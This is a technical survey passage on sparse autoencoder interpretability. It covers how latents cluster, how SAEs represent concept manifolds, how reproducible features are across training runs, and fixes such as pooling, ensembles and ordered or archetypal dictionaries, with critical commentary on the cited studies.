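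Cosine similarity depends only on the decoder directions. Another approach groups latents that are active on the same text, regardless of their directions.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, did this for an SAE with about 16,000 latents in the middle of Gemma-2-2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which latents were active in each block. For each pair of latents, they calculated the phi coefficient

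φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁ₓ n₀ₓ nₓ₁ nₓ₀)

where n₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both are active, n₁₀ the number in which only the first is, and so on, with x standing for either state. This is the ordinary correlation for on/off variables. They then applied spectral clustering to the phi coefficients.

With two clusters, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose cluster split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers. Li and colleagues called these clusters lobes, by analogy with the brain.

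Two tests checked whether latents in the same lobe also point in similar directions. The first compared the lobes with clusters based on cosine similarity, and the second trained a classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction. The controls used shuffled cluster labels in the first test and random decoder directions in the second. The real results were 954 standard deviations above the control in the first test and 74 in the second.

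These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how closely the two groupings agree. With thousands of latents, even a weak relationship produces a result many standard deviations from chance. The lobes are also far too broad to be concepts, because a window of 256 tokens mostly captures what kind of document the model is reading.

The results were weaker at a finer scale. Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms among the decoder directions, where the step from "man" to "woman" would match the step from "king" to "queen". They clustered the differences between pairs of directions with k-means and found mostly noise. Using the model's own early activations, they traced part of the problem to irrelevant properties such as word length. Removing these made the parallelograms much clearer, but the removal method required labels showing which word pairs shared a relation, so it was no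 longer unsupervised.

In a study of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B posted on the forum LessWrong, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom used a stricter criterion, counting two latents as co-active only if both were active on the same token. They measured the strength of the link between two latents by dividing the number of such tokens by the number on which at least one of the two was active. They then removed weak links until the largest connected group had at most 200 latents.

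Only a small share of latents formed clusters, and these clusters became smaller and rarer as the dictionary grew. Most latents in the clusters still made sense individually, but some were easier to understand together. For example, one Gemma cluster contained a latent for "some of" and another for "all of". Both were active on phrases with meanings in between, from "many of" to "almost all of", and their relative strengths tracked the meaning. In other clusters, several latents for different senses of a word were active when the word was ambiguous, as with some uses of "how".

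*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses this kind of clustering to group latents before studying training data with them. It measures the mutual information between the on/off patterns of every pair of latents, keeps the top 1% of pairs, and runs a standard algorithm to find densely linked groups. Dropping groups with fewer than four latents left 814 groups.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Engels and colleagues showed that a group of latents can represent one feature, but not how the feature is divided among them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) proposed a theory of this division in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They treat an activation as a sum of points on several concept manifolds, which are curves or surfaces along which a concept varies. An ordinary one-dimensional feature is the special case where the curve is a straight ray.

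They first checked that Llama 3.1 8B has such manifolds. They filled in templates like "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside" with many values and applied principal component analysis to the activations at layer 19. Days formed a circle, temperatures a line and colours a bowl-shaped surface. Gradually moving an activation from one value to the next also gradually changed the model's predictions, such as the word it used to describe the temperature.

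A manifold needs a certain number of dimensions to contain it, called k here. A position on a circle is a single number, the angle, but the circle lies in a plane, so k = 2. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- **Capture:** a fixed group of at most k latents reconstructs every point. The latents work like coordinate axes, and their values change smoothly along the manifold.
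- **Shattering:** many more than k latents share the manifold, and each is active only on its own stretch. One latent per day of the week would be an example.
- **Dilution:** many more than k latents are involved, and several are active at each point. The active sets overlap and change along the manifold, but no group of k latents is enough for all of it.

They prove that capture occurs when the reconstruction error is small, some k atoms span the manifold's subspace, and the cosine similarity between any two atoms in the dictionary stays below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, this limit is 1/3. Split latents easily exceed it; the base64 latents above had a similarity of 0.5. The proof also assumes that a search algorithm, rather than the SAE's one-pass encoder, finds the codes. Real dictionaries probably don't meet the proof's conditions.

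There is also a reason to expect SAEs to avoid capture. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that an SAE can slightly lower its loss by covering a manifold with more latents, each active less often. This may leave no latents for rarer features.

### Couplings between latents

To find the latents that belong to a manifold, Bhalla and colleagues look at which latents are on or off together. Raw counts can mislead, since two latents may often be active together only because a third factor, such as the topic, activates both. They therefore fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if latent i is active on a token and −1 if it is not. The model gives a whole on/off pattern the probability

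p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the direct link between two latents when the state of every other latent is fixed. In that situation,

4Jᵢⱼ = ln( P(both on) · P(both off) / ( P(only i on) · P(only j on) ) )

If the coupling is positive, each latent makes the other more likely to be active; if it is negative, less likely. If it is zero, the two are independent once the rest are known. For example, if "flour" and "oven" latents are often active together only because a "recipe" latent is active in both cases, their coupling is zero. Correcting for a common cause in this way requires a latent for it, which may be missing because dictionaries are incomplete.

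The signs of the couplings should indicate how the SAE represents a manifold. Under capture, the same few latents are active throughout the manifold, so their couplings are mostly positive. Under shattering, different latents are active at different points, so their couplings are mostly negative. Dilution produces a mix of positive and negative couplings, because latents for the same stretch of the manifold are active together and latents for different stretches are not.

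Positive and negative couplings are both evidence that latents belong together, so Bhalla and colleagues ignore the sign and look for groups of latents with strong couplings. They then apply principal component analysis to each group's codes and check that a few components explain most of the variance, as they should for a low-dimensional manifold.

Negative couplings are hard to measure for rare latents. If two latents are independent and each is active on one token in 1,000, both will be active on about one token in a million. In a sample of a million tokens, the chance of never seeing them together is about 37%. Distinguishing latents that exclude each other from latents that are unrelated therefore takes far more than a million tokens.

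### A benchmark of 48 manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data built from 48 known manifolds, six variants each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They placed each manifold in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and scaled all the manifolds to the same average size. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these points and varied the number of active latents from 3 to 25.

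To measure capture, they kept only the few atoms that best explained a manifold's contribution and calculated how much of the manifold's variance the SAE could still reconstruct. This score was highest with about four active latents per data point. It fell with fewer because unrelated manifolds had to share latents, and with more because of dilution, where several redundant latents were active at each point.

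The groups based on couplings instead matched the true manifolds most clearly with about 8 to 16 active latents, which is closer to what full capture should need. The eight types have one to four dimensions each, averaging about 2.6, so capturing four manifolds at once takes roughly ten latents. An SAE with four active latents can't fully capture four manifolds unless all four are line segments, so its high score presumably reflects an uneven compromise. Even where capture failed, Bhalla and colleagues could use the groups to reconstruct the shapes of all eight types.

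### Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE, including TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, on real activations, with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents. None achieved compact capture. The reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as the number of latents allowed for it rose well past k, so a small fixed group was never enough. They conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime.

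Individual latents typically covered a stretch of a manifold. On the days manifold, different latents dominated around different days. For years, most of the SAEs instead had some latents for the last digit, which were active once every ten years, and others for the decade. To represent 1987, such an SAE would combine a "7" latent with a "1980s" latent. This is close to the efficient code from the colours-and-languages example, where attributes that combine freely get separate directions. A latent can therefore be useful and easy to describe without corresponding to a single stretch of the manifold.

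Bhalla and colleagues point out that capture and shattering both give well-defined groups, because the couplings within a group mostly have the same sign. Dilution blurs the groups, which is why the extra check with principal components is necessary. The method therefore has to work under dilution, where the theory predicts it will be least reliable.

They tried the method anyway on one BatchTopK SAE. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias that they had already identified with labelled data. It also found a group they had not looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text.

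### Does cosine similarity fail?

Bhalla and colleagues also compared five measures of whether two latents belong together: cosine similarity between decoder directions, the chance that one latent is active given that the other is (conditional co-activation), the correlation between their values, pointwise mutual information, and Ising couplings. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the manifolds most clearly. Cosine similarity and correlation did not recover the groups.

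This result seems to contradict Engels and colleagues, who found their circles with cosine similarity. Bhalla and colleagues give two reasons why cosine similarity could fail. Under capture, the atoms that span a manifold can be nearly at right angles to each other. Under tiling, atoms for different stretches may point in different directions, as with Monday and Thursday above.

Both arguments are sound, but the experiment is small. The researchers used labels to select the top three latents for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature). This gives nine latents and 36 pairs, only nine of which are within the same manifold. The researchers judged success by whether blocks were visible in a plot of the similarities. The experiment did not test the hard part of unsupervised discovery, which is finding these latents among the other 33,000 in the dictionary.

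The comparison also leaves out the chaining that makes cosine similarity work on a circle. Engels and colleagues needed only a chain of similar neighbours to group latents, not similarity between every pair. If the three chosen day latents were for Monday, Wednesday and Friday, the chain would be missing Tuesday and Thursday, and the latents would look unrelated even though the full cluster was easy to find.

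Cosine similarity can miss groups that co-activation reveals, but it is still somewhat informative. Li and colleagues found that latents with similar directions tend to be active in the same text, at least at a coarse scale. Conditional co-activation did about as well as the Ising model's couplings, so the comparison gives no clear reason to prefer the more complicated model.

Bhalla and colleagues write that recovering manifolds after training is "possible but unreliable", because many latents respond to more than one thing, which blurs the co-activation pattern. They recommend treating it as a workaround until methods exist that learn manifolds directly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) belongs to a line of work that builds groups into the dictionary from the start.

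### Groups as units

If a concept occupies a manifold, a group of latents may represent it together. An accurate description of one latent may then cover only part of the concept, such as Tuesdays. Strengthening that latent may push the activation off the circle instead of along it, which Bhalla and colleagues suggest is one reason steering with single latents is often unreliable. Because many sets of atoms can cover the same circle equally well, two training runs might represent the same concept with different latents.

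*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) treats the whole set of latents active on a token as a unit, which it calls the activation's signature. It reports preliminary evidence from clustering that these sets are meaningful. However, Clarke and colleagues found that most latents are independent and that even those in clusters usually make sense alone. Groups of latents may therefore be necessary for only some concepts.

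Researchers should therefore test whether a group of latents adds anything beyond its individual latents. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) describes such a test for simplexes, shapes such as triangles in which each corner stands for one possibility and a point inside stands for a mixture of them. For example, a model that is unsure whether a text is in the first, second or third person could represent its uncertainty as a position in a triangle. But several unrelated latents can also produce a triangle in a plot, so Levinson tests whether the position in the shape predicts the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent in the group does.

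Levinson clustered the decoder directions of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B into groups that each lie near a low-dimensional subspace, and selected 13 groups that looked like simplexes. Five passed the test, either near the corners or in the interior. As a control, Levinson grouped latents at random. Only three random groups looked enough like simplexes to be tested, and none of them passed, according to the table of results.

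Three random groups are too few to support a firm conclusion. Even if random groups were as likely to pass as real ones, with five of the 16 groups passing overall, all three random groups would fail about 29% of the time. The random groups were also mostly larger, with 17 to 51 latents compared with 4 to 26 in the real groups, which makes it more likely that a single latent will outperform the group.

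Steering separated the real groups from the random ones even less. Levinson pushed activations towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the text changed as expected. The random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36, and most of the real groups fell in the same range. The highest score, 0.42, went to a group of six latents that seems to represent grammatical person, the only group that both passed the prediction test and could be steered. Within that group, steering worked only towards the corners for first and third person. The judge could not reliably recognise text from the second-person corner even without steering.

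## Do the same features return in a second training run?

Researchers test whether latents reappear by training the same SAE several times with different seeds and comparing the dictionaries. Many latents reappear, but many don't, and the share that do depends heavily on the type of SAE and on what counts as the same latent.

### Matching two dictionaries

A latent's number in the dictionary is arbitrary. Shuffling the latents gives an SAE that behaves identically, so latent 4,071 in one run has no particular connection to latent 4,071 in another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, therefore matched latents by direction:

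1. Compute the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in one dictionary and every decoder direction in the other.
2. Pair each latent with exactly one latent in the other dictionary, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds it efficiently.
3. Repeat both steps with the encoder vectors.
4. Count a latent as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7.

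Two TopK SAEs trained on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their 32,768 latents, even though both were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30%.

The similarity threshold of 0.7 is high. Pythia-160M's activations have 768 entries, and a random direction's best match among 32,768 other random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.15. But most of the unshared latents fell well below the threshold. When the two pairings gave a latent different partners, the average similarity was 0.33, compared with 0.72 when they gave it the same partner.

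Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Each extra run lowered this share by less than the one before, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero. The latents that appeared in every run were mostly those that activate most often. Larger dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced the overlap between runs. Longer training increased it, as did using ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK.

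Latents without a counterpart in the other run can still be interpretable. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted well where it was active, scoring 0.865 out of 1, although its similarity to its assigned partner was only 0.10. Such latents scored lower on average than shared ones, but many had good descriptions. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a single run probably misses some interpretable latents.

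### Good descriptions from random networks

A good description of a feature is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that even two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common.

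To score a description, they showed a language model text with certain tokens marked and asked whether the marks were in the right places for that latent. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. In Pythia-6.9B, latents from the randomised models scored about as well as those from the trained model, and only the control was near 0.5. The gap between trained and randomised models was wider in the smallest models.

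Even a random network gives each token its own characteristic vector, so an SAE can learn latents for individual tokens, and these are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that latents from randomised models tended to be active on only one or a few tokens. Latents in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens in the trained models, but not in the randomised ones. A high score therefore means that the description fits the text, not that the model learned the concept.

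### How often each latent returns

Comparing two runs gives one yes or no per latent. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, instead estimated how often each latent returns. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active per token. All the runs used the same billion tokens in the same order. They took one run as the anchor and computed, for each of its latents,

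p̂ = (number of other runs with a decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) / 95

A latent counts as stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52% of the latents were stable, 10% were unstable and the rest fell in between. The average p̂ was about 0.75. The matching rule used to compute p̂ ignores the encoder and lets two latents share a match, but one-to-one matching gave almost the same result.

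Automated descriptions of unstable latents often concern spelling, such as words that begin with "wr". Stable latents more often represent phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Among descriptions with good scores, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable latents using the descriptions alone, with 88% accuracy on a balanced test of 100.

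To measure how much each group matters, Gerasimov and colleagues set latents to zero and checked how well the SAE still reconstructed the activations and how well GPT-2 predicted text from those reconstructions. Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. The unstable group therefore had about 1.6 times as many activations in total. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage on both measures, so frequency can't explain the difference.

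### Sparsity rules, training time and a random control

Stability also depends on how the SAE chooses its active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several rules on the same layer of GPT-2, always with 16,384 latents:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
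| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active latents.

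The older ReLU design is by far the most stable, but it reconstructs activations less accurately at a similar sparsity. Reducing TopK's active latents from 80 to 32 involves the same tradeoff, more than halving the share of unstable latents but lowering explained variance by four points. JumpReLU partly avoids this. With 93 active latents, it explains as much variance as TopK does with 80 and has about a third as many unstable latents.

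More training helps only up to a point. In the main TopK setting, the share of unstable features fell early and then levelled off, reaching about 8% at ten billion tokens. The share of stable features kept rising, but more and more slowly.

The share of unstable latents was quite different in other models. In three layers of Gemma-2 2B, it was between 0.5% and 4%. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6% with 16,384 latents to 47% with 65,536, but in layer 4 of GPT-2 it fell from 22% to 9% with the same increase in dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries overlap less therefore does not always hold.

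Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply and most latents became unstable, across a wide range of similarity thresholds. The latents' descriptions could still score highly, as Heap and colleagues had found with Pythia. Stability therefore shows a difference between trained and random models that description scores may not show.

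It is unclear why the random network's latents fail to return. If they mostly detect single tokens, one might expect every run to find the same ones. One possible reason is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these dictionaries had only 16,384 latents, so each run may cover a different selection of tokens or group them differently.

### A shared subspace with different directions

When a latent doesn't return, the new dictionary may have no latents in that part of activation space, or it may cover the same part with different directions. One would expect the second outcome when an SAE has shattered or diluted a concept manifold.

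Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. They trained a classifier on one run to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions, and it worked almost as well on another run, with an F1 score of roughly 0.7 on both. The directions of unstable latents tend to lie in the same region in each run, even though individual directions rarely return.

That region also spans somewhat fewer dimensions than the one containing the stable latents, as measured by effective rank. Effective rank equals n when a set of directions spreads evenly over n dimensions. For unstable latents it was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable ones. The unstable latents are therefore "lower-rank" only relative to the stable ones, since they still spread over some 450 to 500 dimensions.

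Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data to show how a shared region can produce unstable latents. The data had 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features, and they trained several TopK SAEs with different seeds to reconstruct these sums.

Features in a plane are hard to identify because some of them can add up to another. For example, if three features have length 1 and lie at angles of 0°, 60° and 120°, the first plus the third equals the second. When an activation contains that vector, we can't tell from the activation whether the second feature was active or the other two were. The SAE can therefore use different directions in the plane and still reconstruct the activations.

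The results fit this account. The SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the other 20 returned only about 25% of the time and matched the true features poorly. As a group, though, they spanned subspaces that were much more similar across runs than chance would produce.

Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the missing matches, though. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, two directions match if they are less than about 46° apart. If each run's 20 latents had been spread around the plane, nearly every latent would have had a match. The latents must have bunched together in parts of the plane that differed between the two runs, or had components outside it.

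Clustering could partly recover the lost features. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations on which exactly one unstable latent was active, and added the SAE's reconstruction error to that latent's contribution. If the SAE represents the other features correctly, the result is close to the true feature that the latent was approximating. They ran k-means on these corrected vectors and replaced the unstable decoder directions with the centroids, which were considerably closer to the true features. The method requires knowing how many features lie in the plane, so it is a diagnostic and not yet a way to train SAEs.

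### When two runs should agree

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a theorem about when dictionaries should match. One SAE trains on a full sample of activations and the other on a random fraction of it. The theorem has four conditions:

1. Both runs use the same architecture and the same loss.
2. As the sample grows, the average loss on each run's data approaches the average over all possible activations.
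3. Training gets close to the lowest achievable loss.
4. Apart from reordering, only one set of encoder and decoder directions has the lowest average loss, and any set that differs from it by a given amount is worse by at least some fixed margin.

Under these conditions, as the sample grows,

min ‖D₁ − PD₂‖ → 0

where the minimum is over all ways P of reordering the rows of the second dictionary. The same holds for the encoder vectors. The proof is short. Conditions 1 to 3 bring both runs close to the lowest average loss. Condition 4 says that any dictionary with nearly the lowest loss is close to the best one. Both dictionaries are therefore close to the same one, and so to each other.

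The last two conditions are the hardest to meet. Features that share a plane probably violate condition 4. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to a failure of condition 3, since the loss has many local minima where training can get stuck. The theorem doesn't show which condition fails in a real SAE, but the plateau near 8% suggests that a shortage of data isn't the only problem.

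The experiments of Ghosh and colleagues show how much data matters before any such plateau. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million, using the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
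| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

"Same partner" means only that the encoder and decoder pairings agree, while "shared" also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7.

Reconstruction converges much sooner than the features do. On average, the BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens recovered only 0.7 percentage points less of the model's loss than the references did, but shared only about 2% of their latents with them. Someone who checked only reconstruction could easily think that the small run had learned the same dictionary.

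The high "same partner" figures may be misleading. In two of the three example pairs the paper lists, the matched latents have the same index number in both dictionaries, and one of those pairs has an average similarity below 0.2. Matching numbers would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. If the runs shared a seed, many partners may be recognisable only because they began as the same random vector.

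### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to identify them from a single run. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using three seeds and one billion tokens. They counted a latent as stable if both of the other runs contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

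About 64% of the latents were stable with 64 active latents per token, 56% with 128, and only 3.4% with 256. Part of the drop at 256 is due to dead latents, which made up 69% of the dictionary. But even among the latents that were active reasonably often, only about 16% were stable.

A second training run may well learn different features, because the sparse code may not be unique. If each activation is a combination of k atoms, a standard condition for uniqueness is that every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent, meaning that no atom in the set is a weighted sum of the others. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so at most 512 atoms can be linearly independent, and the condition fails for any k above 256. Real activations are noisy, so uniqueness probably fails at much smaller values of k.

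Lim and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on six statistics of each latent, including how often it is active, how strongly, and how much worse the reconstruction is without it. At k = 64, the classifier separated stable from unstable latents with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency alone. The test excluded latents that returned in only one of the other two runs, which are presumably the hardest to classify. A classifier trained on Pythia-70M reached an AUROC of 0.846 on Pythia-160M. It reached 0.772 on GPT-2 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to suit that model.

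The best single predictor of whether a latent returned was crowding, the average similarity between its decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary (AUROC 0.816). Latents in crowded areas returned more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated latents to be the stable ones.

Most matches seem to be real, even though a latent in a crowded area has more chances to be matched, including wrongly. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing activations. Matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 at k = 64, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03.

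### Why the percentages are not comparable

The four studies report shared or stable latents between about 2% and 81%, but they measure different things:

| Study | Model | Comparison | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, Llama 3 8B | Two seeds | Encoder and decoder agree on the partner, both at 0.7 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Mainly GPT-2 | One seed against 95 others | Decoder at 0.7 in at least 95% of runs |
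| Ghosh and colleagues | Mainly Gemma-2-2B | Less data against 500 million tokens | Encoder and decoder agree on the partner, both at 0.7 |
| Lim and colleagues | Mainly Pythia-70M | One seed against two others | Decoder at 0.7 in both runs |

The number of runs alone greatly affects how many latents count as stable. A latent that returns in 90% of runs has a 90% chance of appearing in one other run and an 81% chance of appearing in both of two others. It would rarely count as stable against 95 others, because it would have to return in at least 91 of them. The 42% from Paulo and Belrose is therefore best compared with the 75% average from Gerasimov and colleagues, not with the 52% of latents that were stable. Even then, the models differ, and only Paulo and Belrose required the encoders to match.

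The measured agreement between two dictionaries can also vary with the metric and with which latents are included. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures: the average similarity of each latent to its best match, the share of latents whose best match exceeds 0.7, and the share that meet the stricter rule of Paulo and Belrose. It also filters out latents whose encoder and decoder vectors barely agree, whereas dead latents count as failures in the 3.4% figure above. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) argues for using the average similarity after matching as a common measure, which would make such results easier to compare.

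Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same data in the same order, so their figures reflect only the effect of changing the starting weights. Changing the data order as well could lower these figures.

### Pooling latents from several runs

If some latents return and others don't, one remedy is to keep the ones that do. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary this way:

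1. Go through the latents of several runs one by one. Add a latent to the pool only if its similarity to every latent already there is below 0.7.
2. Count how often each pooled latent appears across the runs.
3. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 most frequent ones, and train it briefly, on about two million tokens.

Step 1 is a simple form of clustering in which the first latent of each cluster represents the rest. The result can depend on the order in which the latents are processed. Suppose three latents lie in a plane at 0°, 40° and 80°. Neighbours have a similarity of 0.77, but the outer two have a similarity of only 0.17. If the latent at 0° comes first, the pool keeps it and the one at 80°. If the latent at 40° comes first, the pool keeps only that one.

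The new SAE explained about as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents, even when the pool came from only a few runs. On SAEBench it did slightly better on sparse probing and automated interpretation, and slightly worse on the two tests that switch latents off. An SAE that started from the least frequent latents did much worse, even worse than one trained just as briefly from random weights.

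This is the best result so far for combining stability with accurate reconstruction, but it requires several full training runs. The final training also moved some latents back towards directions that recur less often across training runs. Unstable directions therefore seem somewhat useful for reconstruction, even though removing any one of them does little harm.

### Ensembles

In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) keep all the latents instead of selecting some. In naive bagging, they average the reconstructions of several SAEs that differ only in their random seeds. This is the same as joining the dictionaries end to end and dividing every entry of the code by the number of SAEs. In boosting, they train the SAEs one after another, each on what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct.

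With eight SAEs per ensemble on Gemma-2 2B, bagging had a stability of 0.63 and boosting 0.58, compared with 0.27 for a single SAE with as many latents as the whole ensemble. But the measure favours bagging, because it takes each latent's highest similarity to any latent in four other runs, and each bagged run contains eight separately trained SAEs. A latent that appears in 10% of SAEs has a 34% chance of appearing in at least one of four SAEs, and a 97% chance of appearing in at least one of the 32 SAEs in four bagged runs. Bagging can therefore raise the score without making any single SAE more reproducible.

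Bagging also fills the ensemble with near-duplicate latents, which pooling would remove. In SAEBench's profession-and-gender test, Gadgil and colleagues switched off the 20 latents most closely related to gender. Bagging did worse than the single large SAE on all four pairs of professions, probably because duplicates of the gender latents were still active. Boosting did better than both bagging and the single large SAE.

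### Ordered dictionaries

Ordered dictionaries change the training loss instead, so they need only one run. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) extends the Matryoshka SAE, in which each of a few nested dictionaries must reconstruct the activation on its own. The ordered SAE applies the same requirement to every possible dictionary size: the first latent alone, the first two, and so on. Swapping two latents changes the loss, so each latent has a definite place in the order.

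They state a theorem that the true dictionary, with its features in order of frequency, has the lowest loss if the activations are exact sparse sums and the true atoms meet the uniqueness condition described above. This looks too strong. Suppose the most frequent feature often occurs together with a later one. Tilting the first atom slightly towards the later feature reduces the error of the smallest dictionaries in proportion to the tilt, but increases the error of the full dictionary only in proportion to the tilt squared. A slightly mixed dictionary therefore has a lower total loss than the true one.

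On artificial data with 100 known features, the ordered SAE's features had an average similarity of 0.81 to the true ones, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary SAE and 0.50 for the better of two Matryoshka versions. In a second experiment on artificial data, the ordered SAE was only about as consistent as the alternatives.

On Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 4,096 latents, the early latents of the ordered dictionary were more stable than those of the Matryoshka SAEs, but the ordered dictionary as a whole was less stable on average. It may suit a researcher who needs only the first thousand or so latents. A fixed order has limited value in itself, because the Hungarian algorithm can already match latents between runs whatever their order.

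Archetypal SAEs, which tie their atoms to the training data, are another attempt to make single runs agree.

### Stable latents can still mix concepts

If a latent is stable across runs, it is unlikely to be an accident of the starting weights. Stability is much weaker evidence against side effects of the loss, the data or the architecture, because these are the same in every run. For example, absorption lowers the loss whatever the seed, so a latent for words starting with S that fails to fire on "short" could appear in every run and count as stable.

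Feature splitting produces groups of latents with similar decoder directions, and latents with many close neighbours are the most likely to return in a second run. Some stable latents may therefore be fragments of a broader concept that each run splits in the same way. Lim and colleagues did not test this possibility. They also point out that matched latents respond to the same text but may not play the same causal role in the model.

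Matching at 0.7 can even make a mixture of two concepts look like a stable feature. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions, and a latent in the anchor run points exactly halfway between them. Its similarity to each concept is 0.71. If every other run has learned a separate latent for each concept, the mixed latent will have a match in all of them and count as perfectly stable, although no other run contains it.

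## Methods that learn clusters and directions together

The clustering methods described so far group the latents of a finished dictionary. Other methods make clustering part of the decomposition. Some build their atoms from cluster centroids, and others replace single directions with regions or small subspaces.

### Atoms made from real activations

An ordinary SAE can point its decoder directions anywhere, even where no activation lies, which is one reason two runs can end up with different dictionaries. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, limit this freedom by making every atom a weighted average of real activations. The idea comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical method from 1994. The dictionary is

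D = WC

where each row of C is a point from the data, and each row of W holds weights that are zero or positive and add up to 1. Training adjusts W and the encoder but leaves C fixed.

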